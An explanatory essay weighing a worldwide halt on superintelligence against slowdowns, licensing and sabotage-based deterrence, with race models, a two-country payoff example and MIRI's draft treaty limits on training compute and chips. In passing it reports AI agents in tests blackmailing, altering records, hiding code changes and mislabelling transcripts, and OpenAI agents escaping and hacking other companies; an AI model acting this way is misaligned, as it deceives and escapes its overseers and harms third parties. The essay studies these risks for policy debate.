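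Later research gives some idea of why the fixes might last. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the scores, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits. So good behaviour can spread well beyond the training examples if developers choose the right ones, but they could easily choose the wrong ones and still get excellent test results.

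Early evidence also supports the second half of Aschenbrenner's plan, in which AI does the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and had them invent training methods to reduce each one. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could check their progress against public benchmarks, and nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence is sincere.

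Leike accepts this limit and calls present work alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. He hopes nobody will have to align a superintelligence directly. He thinks it would be enough to build an automated researcher about as good as a human, check its work while that is still possible, and let it solve the harder problem. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve it quickly, while stronger ones might already be dangerous. A commenter on Leike's post argues that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones, and there might be nobody independent left to catch them.

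New problems have also appeared as old ones have eased. A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog acknowledged progress on the original blackmail tests, then described agents in other simulated settings altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. This is roughly what we would expect if developers can fix whatever they know how to measure. Whether that is enough depends on whether anyone could still fix a superintelligence after its first serious failure. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, seems to hold a similar view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

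The optimists' evidence is stronger than MIRI's account of alignment suggests. It has lowered the odds that today's methods fail outright at around human level, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. It also strengthens Aschenbrenner's argument for a national race, because the better developers get at making AI do what they want, the more it matters who the developers are. Leike notes that it would be pretty easy to train an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

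### Racing to the precipice

Even if careful work could make superintelligence safe, competitors might not do it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

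A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway and its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if μ/(*en*) is more than 1. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, so with more teams, each has less reason to be careful.

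Suppose μ = 2, so that the difference between the best and worst possible teams counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution, and suppose the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1). The risk of disaster is then zero with two teams, 33% with three and 60% with five. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the risk. With two teams and the same values, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own capability, and to 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everything is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that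 case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Much of this model supports the case for a halt. Fewer competitors and less hostility make disaster less likely, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as one way out of the race to the bottom. But the model also supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy American lead, because a team with a large enough lead takes every precaution when capabilities are public. The information result is a problem for a treaty too, since each side would learn from inspections how capable the other was, and that knowledge would make the race more dangerous if the treaty later collapsed.

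The model can't settle the dispute because it assumes that a team willing to wait can always reach total safety (*s* = 1), which is the point the two camps disagree about. MIRI's position is, in effect, that nobody currently knows how to get *s* anywhere near 1, however patient they are. If the highest achievable safety were 0.5, a single team with no rivals would still cause a disaster half the time.

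### A two-country example

How dangerous would superintelligence have to be before a country preferred a halt? Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries can each halt or race. A mutual halt is worth 80 to each country, winning the race 100, losing it 40 and a catastrophe 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If anyone builds superintelligence, it causes a catastrophe with probability *p*.

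If the other country has stopped, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) and keeping to the halt is worth 80, so racing is tempting only if *p* is below 20%. This is a slight problem for Scher and colleagues' argument that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. In this example, a 10% chance would make both countries want a halt, but each would still be tempted to cheat, because racing would be worth 90 and keeping to the halt only 80.

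If the other country is racing, then racing too is worth 70(1 − *p*) and stopping alone is worth 40(1 − *p*), so racing is better unless catastrophe is certain. The country that stops faces the same danger and also loses the race, so even a government terrified of superintelligence has no reason here to stop by itself. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that a second racer may add to the danger, but if the risk is 10% with one racer, it would have to be above 48% with two before stopping alone became the better choice.

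Suppose the two countries have agreed to halt, and if one cheats, the other has a probability *d* of catching it in time to stop the project, leaving the cheating country with 40. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + 40*d*. The halt holds if this is less than 80, so *d* must exceed (20 − 100*p*)/(60 − 100*p*). This threshold is 20% at *p* = 10%, about 27% at *p* = 5%, and about 33% at *p* = 0.

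A halt can therefore hold with poor inspections if governments fear superintelligence enough, and it can hold without any such fear if inspections are good enough. Even at *p* = 0, the required *d* is only about one third, so inspectors could miss two cheats in three, provided getting caught was as bad for the cheater as the example assumes.

Estimates of *p* from well-known figures fall both above and below 20%. Scher and colleagues quote Bengio's "twenty percent" and Amodei's 10–25%, and MIRI quotes Hinton giving 10% on one occasion and more than 50% on another. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment could be as low as 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. These people weren't all answering the same question, and a rushed secret project would presumably be more dangerous than the careful one Greenblatt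 describes. But even at 7%, the halt would need only about a 25% chance of detection.

A country may cheat out of fear of being left behind as well as out of greed. At *p* = 25%, neither country would want to race against one that had stopped. But if a country thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that the other is already cheating and won't be caught, it does better by cheating too. So inspections matter even between two frightened governments, because each needs to know that the other has stopped.

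All of this depends heavily on the payoffs, as a few changes show:

| Change to the example | Cheating tempts if *p* is below | *d* needed at *p* = 10% | *d* needed at *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Mutual halt worth 90 | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Mutual halt worth 60 | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| Winning worth 200 | 60% | 71% | 75% |
| Country caught cheating keeps 60 | 20% | 33% | 50% |

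One assumption in the original numbers favors the advocates. A mutual halt is worth 80 and an even race at most 70, so both countries would prefer the halt even if superintelligence were perfectly safe. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases might value the halt at only 60. If both countries shared that view, they would prefer a race unless *p* was above about 14%, and at lower risks they would have no treaty to cheat on. Aschenbrenner might value winning at 200, since it means lasting dominance. With the halt still at 80, both countries would then prefer a race until *p* reached a third.

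The numbers are also very unfavorable to the case for a halt in another respect. With catastrophe at 0, losing to a rival is more than halfway from winning to extinction, and many people would think it much less bad than that. If catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead, cheating stops being tempting once *p* is above about 1.8%, and the evidence on alignment would have to be extraordinarily good to bring a government's estimate of *p* below that. Stopping alone would still be a mistake, because the other country's race would expose everyone to the same catastrophe.

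The two governments also don't need to agree on *p*. With the original payoffs, a government that put the risk at 15% would keep to the halt if it thought its chance of getting caught was above 11%, while one that put the risk at 2% would need to think that chance was above 31%. Inspections therefore have to be good enough to deter the less worried government, whether that is Beijing or Washington.

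## Why a worldwide ban, and not regulation, a slowdown or deterrence?

A worldwide halt would require more of governments than any other response, so its advocates must show that easier measures would not be enough. Scher and colleagues consider alternatives including licensing, defensive technology, a joint international project, and racing ahead while slowing down rivals. They conclude that the only acceptable plan is to prevent superintelligence until the catastrophic risks are under control, though they concede that bans are usually a bad way to deal with dangerous technologies.

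Scher and colleagues mostly ask whether an alternative to a halt would be enough to prevent disaster, and usually it wouldn't be. This risks holding the alternatives to a higher standard than the halt, because a halt that nobody adopts wouldn't be enough either, and they accept that the political will for one doesn't exist yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 25%. A halt would cut it to 5% but has a 10% chance of adoption, while a licensing law would cut it only to 20% but has a 50% chance. Campaigning for the halt would then reduce the risk by an expected 2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the law. Small changes to the numbers would reverse the result, and a government could try for both. But even if MIRI is right that every alternative is insufficient, some of them may still be worth having.

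### Plans that stop short of a halt

Under a national licensing scheme, a developer would need government permission to train or release a powerful model, and would have to pass safety tests to get it. Amodei now wants something close to this. Lifland (2026) quotes his principles in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. They would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would also examine the models, and the government could block a model's release or even its use inside the company.

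MIRI's objection to regulation is that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that we judge AI as we judge airlines, by how long they have gone without a crash. But regulators can certify an aircraft because engineers understand fairly well what makes one crash, and they learned much of that by investigating crashes. No regulator has comparable knowledge about superintelligence, and if MIRI is right, nobody would survive the first disaster to investigate it. A national law also wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

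Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a law that made every developer as careful as the best one could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who wants a halt, supports risk assessments and testing, and thinks the government should have the power to block models, although he expects endless disputes about when to use that power because the science of risk assessment is so poor. So the two sides mostly agree that licensing would help, but disagree about how much danger would remain.

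MIRI thinks that if the United States paused alone, the pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and nobody expects alignment to be solved in that time. People who still favour stopping first want to use the time to persuade others. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, under this plan the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

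A parallel argument concerns whether a company should pause alone. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) attacks the idea that a safety-minded company must stop on principle, with no plan for what happens if its rivals carry on. Alexander wants a global pause, but thinks companies that care about alignment should keep their lead in case that doesn't happen. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) answers that a sensible pause would be conditional. The company would move its staff to alignment and product work, invite other companies to follow, and resume training if they didn't.

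In the two-country example, a conditional pause looks much better than a permanent one. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 63 to each country and a mutual halt is worth 80. Suppose one country stops for a few months to see whether the other will follow, and a failed attempt cuts its chance of winning the race from 50% to 40%. Racing from that position is worth 57.6. The country therefore loses 5.4 if the attempt fails and gains 17 if it leads to a halt that holds, so the attempt is worth making if the chance of success is above about 24%. That chance is not out of reach, but most people would currently put the chance of Beijing or Washington following the other's lead well below it.

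Rivals could also build superintelligence together. In 2023 Miotti co-wrote a proposal for a multinational consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. A single project would have no competitors to race, so it could take its time. But an international body would know no more about alignment than a company does, so it might still build a misaligned superintelligence, even if it worked carefully and all its members agreed. Scher and colleagues leave room for a joint project later, and suggest a globally monitored one as a possible condition for lifting the halt.

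A joint project would also save less trouble than it seems to. Each member would want proof that the others weren't running secret projects, which would require most of the same inspections as a halt. The members would then have to agree on who controls the result. The best argument for a joint project is that governments might accept a ban more readily if they got a share in the project in return.

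Another approach is to leave AI development alone and build defences against the threats it creates, which is how societies handle most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues think this will fail at least once. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually gain the advantage, attackers may get better tools before the defences are ready.

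This year's experience with software supports both sides. Anthropic's June statement *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. Anthropic had held the model back from general release, so defenders got it first. But finding flaws soon became easier than fixing them, which is roughly the gap that Scher and colleagues worry about. According to Axios, Altman has similarly said that pacing AI development would give society time to "harden" against each new level of capability. Defence plus a slowdown is a reasonable plan against people who misuse AI. It is hard to see how it would help against a misaligned superintelligence, which would by definition be better than the defenders at finding flaws they had missed.

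A short pause might be enough if AI did the alignment research. In a version Alexander describes as a fallback, the leading safety-minded companies would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. They would use AI systems on the brink of superintelligence for alignment research, then release a hopefully aligned superintelligence at the last possible moment. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but can't think of a much better one for a world that fails to stop the race. Scher and colleagues say it might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. The plan requires the early systems either to be aligned already or to do useful, honest work despite being misaligned, and they think it would be difficult to be confident of either.

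An April 2026 experiment by Anthropic shows how far such research has got. Anthropic asked teams of AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. This is impressive, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The transfer problem matters a lot because Alexander's fallback depends on methods developed with weaker systems still working on stronger ones.

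The remaining alternative is to wait until the danger is clearer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a good argument for having waited until now. In 2023 models were too weak to deceive or hack in any significant way, so using a pause to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are a "gold mine" of information by comparison. I think this is mostly right about 2023, when it would have been hard to say what researchers should do during a pause. But the same argument could always justify waiting longer, since next year's models will presumably teach researchers more than this year's.

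MIRI replies that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so the world has to stop before someone trains a dangerous system. Until then, governments only need to control training, which takes a great many chips in one place. Afterwards, they also need to control who runs the model. Running it takes far fewer chips, so monitoring would have to be much more intrusive. If the model can do AI research, it might also find more efficient algorithms that undermine the limits on hardware.

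Warnings can also arrive late. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. The public didn't learn of it until late July, and only in August learned that it was worse than OpenAI's first account had implied. But people did respond to the warning when it came. Within about a week, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter about slowing down, and Amodei names the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind. Most of the response so far consists of proposals, however, and a faster-moving danger might not leave time for those.

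### Deterrence by sabotage

The plans discussed so far all rely on developers or governments choosing to be careful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on fear of attack instead. It is by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). Their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

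Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through AI. It would begin by spying on the project. It could then interfere covertly, for instance by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run in ways that look like ordinary faults. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. A state that expects this response has little reason to start such a project.

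States are supposed to leave ordinary AI development alone and attack only a project that could give one state lasting superiority over the others, above all one that hands AI research over to AI and sets off recursive self-improvement. A rival would have a motive to stop such a project because its success would leave the rival at the winner's mercy, and its failure might produce a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, be more open about what their data centres are doing, and build them far from cities.

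MAIM is attractive because it needs very little trust. Each country uses its own spies and saboteurs, where a treaty would use inspectors. This is another way to provide *d*, the chance of catching and stopping a cheat in the two-country example, and even a modest *d* was enough to sustain the halt there.

The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the MAIM strategy came out. Under MAD, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, based on an estimate of what is happening inside a rival's computers. The decisive step towards superintelligence might be a change to training code that can't be seen from outside the building. A government might therefore start a needless war by acting too early, or act too late to stop the project. David Abecassis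 of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer red lines, set further back from the danger.

If sabotage is easy today, each state also has a reason to bury its data centres, spread them out and keep copies of its models in several places. A rival that sees this happening knows that its threat will soon be worthless, and may carry it out while it still can. Nuclear deterrence has a similar weakness, but submarines helped by making it almost impossible to destroy a country's weapons in one blow. Under MAIM, a data centre that nobody can reach makes things less stable, because deterrence depends on the projects staying vulnerable.

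MAIM also does nothing to stop states from running the same risk together. If the United States and China automate AI research at about the same rate, neither is bidding for dominance and neither has an obvious reason to attack, but both might lose control of what they build. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese or American monopoly can tolerate that gap, but MIRI sees loss of control as most of the problem.

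The best reply from MAIM's defenders is that states can make these threats whatever anyone thinks of them, so the only choice is between deterrence with clear rules and deterrence without them. That is persuasive, but it doesn't count against a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty also allows force as a last resort, but it would add the two things MAIM most obviously lacks, a line that states have agreed on in advance and inspectors who can tell them whether someone has crossed it.

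### The slowdown proposals of 2026

When MIRI published its draft treaty, the leading AI companies had shown little interest in slowing down. During 2026, several said publicly that they might have to slow down.

In the first statement, on 4 June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the *option* of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, and that it expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic noted that a company can hide a training run much more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but thought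 this would mostly change which developer was in the lead.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein agreed with the warning but noted that the statement never mentioned China, an odd omission from a plan that depends on several countries. Goldstein doubted that anyone could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of AI chips, and the world's total AI computing capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022.

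The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July and had 1,386 signatories by September. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the ability to pause later rather than a pause now. A few went further. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

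Amodei's essay of 12 September was the first of these documents to call for an actual slowdown. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was OpenAI's runaway agents. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

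For the final step, Amodei described a series of possible agreements, each harder to reach than the one before. In the first, governments would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. In the second, they would have models tested before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting", and hoped it would gain a year or two for alignment research. ABC News reported that Altman and Elon Musk also said that month that AI development needed to slow down, but it listed pushback from President Trump among the obstacles.

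On 30 November Amodei gave figures for the speed limit. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version. In the same essay Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The top rung of the September ladder therefore seems to have been included mainly for completeness.

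Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Their proposal would still let AI exceed human intelligence up to a limit, whereas MIRI wants to stop before AI reaches human level.

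OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit because it would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it leaves out. The push towards reinforcement learning may be the most important drawback for safety, since training on long tasks this way may teach a model to commit fraud that nobody notices.

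### Whether slower is safe

Amodei argues that a country slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" under the speed limit would give up little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. He compares the limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles a country could have. The comparison is imperfect because a speed limit restricts only how quickly AI becomes more capable, not how capable it can get, so two countries that fully complied would still reach superintelligence.

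Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the objection with an analogy. He imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only sane response is to stop the car. In this analogy, Amodei had offered to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day waiting period, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure.

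Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a 60–90 day waiting period applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These are medians of very wide distributions, from a group whose forecasts have moved a lot this year. But they would have to be wrong by a large factor for a waiting period of this length to give Amodei the year or two he hopes for.

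A delay removes the danger, rather than only postponing it, if it lasts at least as long as the extra time alignment needs. If that time is equally likely to be anything from zero to 20 years, a five-month delay would be enough about 2% of the time and a two-year delay 10% of the time. If it is equally likely to be anything from zero to three years, the chances rise to about 14% and 67%. Someone with Amodei's view of alignment can therefore reasonably think that a two-year slowdown would remove most of the risk, while someone with MIRI's view can reasonably think that it would remove very little, but neither should be satisfied with five months.

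Häggström's metaphor is a weaker argument against slowing down than it appears, because it works only if the driver can see nothing at all. If the driver can see 20 metres ahead, slowing down helps, since below a certain speed the car can stop before the edge. Amodei thinks current models give developers some view of what is coming. MIRI thinks the most dangerous problems will appear only in systems too capable to stop. If so, developers would discover those problems too late.

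The proposals also differ in what allows development to continue, which probably matters more than the speed. A waiting period ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Pachocki's limits would stay in place until companies met a condition, so if they never met it, they would have agreed to something very like a halt. The weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the condition is met, and for now that would be the companies themselves. Lifland doubts that anyone can judge this well yet, and would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which outsiders could at least check.

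None of this would satisfy the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI, which want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. A speed limit would let companies build it a little later. Before the industry's proposals appeared, Scher and colleagues had already considered a pause of about five years, much longer than any of those proposals. They thought it might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. They preferred to plan for a halt lasting decades, which governments could end early if alignment turned out to be easier than expected.

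The slowdown proposals can still be useful to advocates of a halt. Lifland calls Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction, and MIRI's plan starts with transparency and small commitments. Either policy would need outside evaluators and ways to check what a company is training. But governments might adopt a short waiting period, conclude that they have dealt with the problem, and lose interest in anything stronger. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but no proposal so far specifies what evidence would lead a company to that conclusion.

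## What would the halt forbid, how long would it last, and what would it cost?

The most detailed account of what a halt would forbid is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI. It bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could apply that test to a real system in time to act on the result, so the working rules limit things that people can count, mainly arithmetic operations and chips. Governments would assume that anyone who breaks these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

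An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision, including one to inspect a suspicious site on its own territory. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

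Other countries could join and recommend amendments, but the council could rewrite the treaty without their consent. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers because the rules may have to change quickly, though they leave room for more council members. They expect powerful states to join only if it serves their interests, so states such as France and Britain would presumably bargain for seats.

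### The limits on training and chips

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report it in advance and let the technical body's staff examine all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

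People could keep using existing models, but further training (post-training) could use no more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP cap. Many have published weights that nobody can withdraw, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications to them.

The cap is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so training either again would be illegal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, has estimated about 2×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. By that estimate, Grok 4 used about 500 times the cap, and the newest models of 2026 have probably used more. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, could reach the cap in about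 three hours.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They set the computing cap low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer working at the cap in December 2026 could do about as well as one using 4×10^24 FLOP in August 2025, roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1. If governments adopted the same cap in August 2030, it would allow models about as good as those trained on 2.4×10^26 FLOP in 2025, or half of Grok 4's total. The cap in the draft would therefore have to fall the longer governments took to agree.

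The chip limit is meant to stop people from training in secret. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By Scher and colleagues' optimistic estimate, they could do 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

The chip limit does much less to enforce the rule on existing models. The same 16 chips could reach the post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so someone could illegally improve a powerful open model without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 chips, which would only double the time to about 20 weeks.

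Few private individuals would come near the limit. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them match roughly 50 to 160 PCs. But a large gaming café might have to register, because the draft treats chips in the same place as a single cluster and includes hardware that people could repurpose for AI.

Each country would have 120 days to register its larger clusters and gather them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, but the council could limit annual production. The limit is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips, which would shorten its *breakout time*, the time it would need to build superintelligence once it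 began breaking the agreement.

### Why research is included

A cap on computing power would not work for long by itself. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, then after ten years a developer could match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today with about 1/59,000 of the computing, which 16 H100s could do in under 20 minutes. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

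The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited kind. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no way to make a halt last without it.

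### What a hospital, a car maker and a university could still do

A hospital could keep using its existing chatbots and diagnostic software. It could also train a new model to read scans without asking permission, if training took less than 10^22 FLOP. The draft encourages drug discovery and medical diagnostics, and the technical body could authorise medical training runs even above 10^24 FLOP. The hospital would not get next year's better general-purpose model, and this loss may be larger than it sounds if general-purpose models turn out to be better at medicine than specialised ones.

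Self-driving cars could get the same kind of exception, but for any run above 10^22 FLOP, a car maker would have to show inspectors all its code and data, presumably including video its cars had recorded on public roads. The draft requires supervised access and forbids inspectors to take data away, but a German company might still hesitate to show its best work to officials from its two largest rivals. The draft also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, and defines them broadly enough to include the chips that drive cars. Without another exception, cars in 2040 might have to run on chips from the year the halt began.

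University computer scientists could still train small models and apply AI to materials or the climate. But if the technical body prohibited research into more efficient ways to train language models, they would have to stop doing that work and stop teaching it. Most alignment research would probably remain legal because the draft restricts only work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. However, alignment research can be hard to separate from work that advances AI capabilities. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback is used to make models behave, but it also makes them much more useful.

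These examples all assume that governments can safely leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues made that assumption in August 2025, when no existing AI seemed able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. The assumption is much weaker now that OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks without help. A halt that began today would have to stop people from using these models for AI research, or accept that some would. Companies already monitor their users for attempts to make biological weapons and could presumably watch for AI research too, but nobody could monitor an open model on someone's own machines in the same way. The halt would therefore be somewhat more intrusive than the 2025 draft suggests.

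### How the other proposals compare

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came with its own treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft closely resembles MIRI's agreement, and *Article I* is almost word for word the same in both. Its drafters admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, and PauseAI's proposal differ more from MIRI's agreement.

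| | What it forbids | Threshold | Who runs it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | A council begun by the United States and China | No end date |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and systems that can escape their environment | Licences for models above a certain size | National regulators, then an international system | At least 20 years |
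| PauseAI | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | GPT-4, or about 2×10^25 FLOP | An agency created by all UN members | Until such systems are safe and under democratic control |

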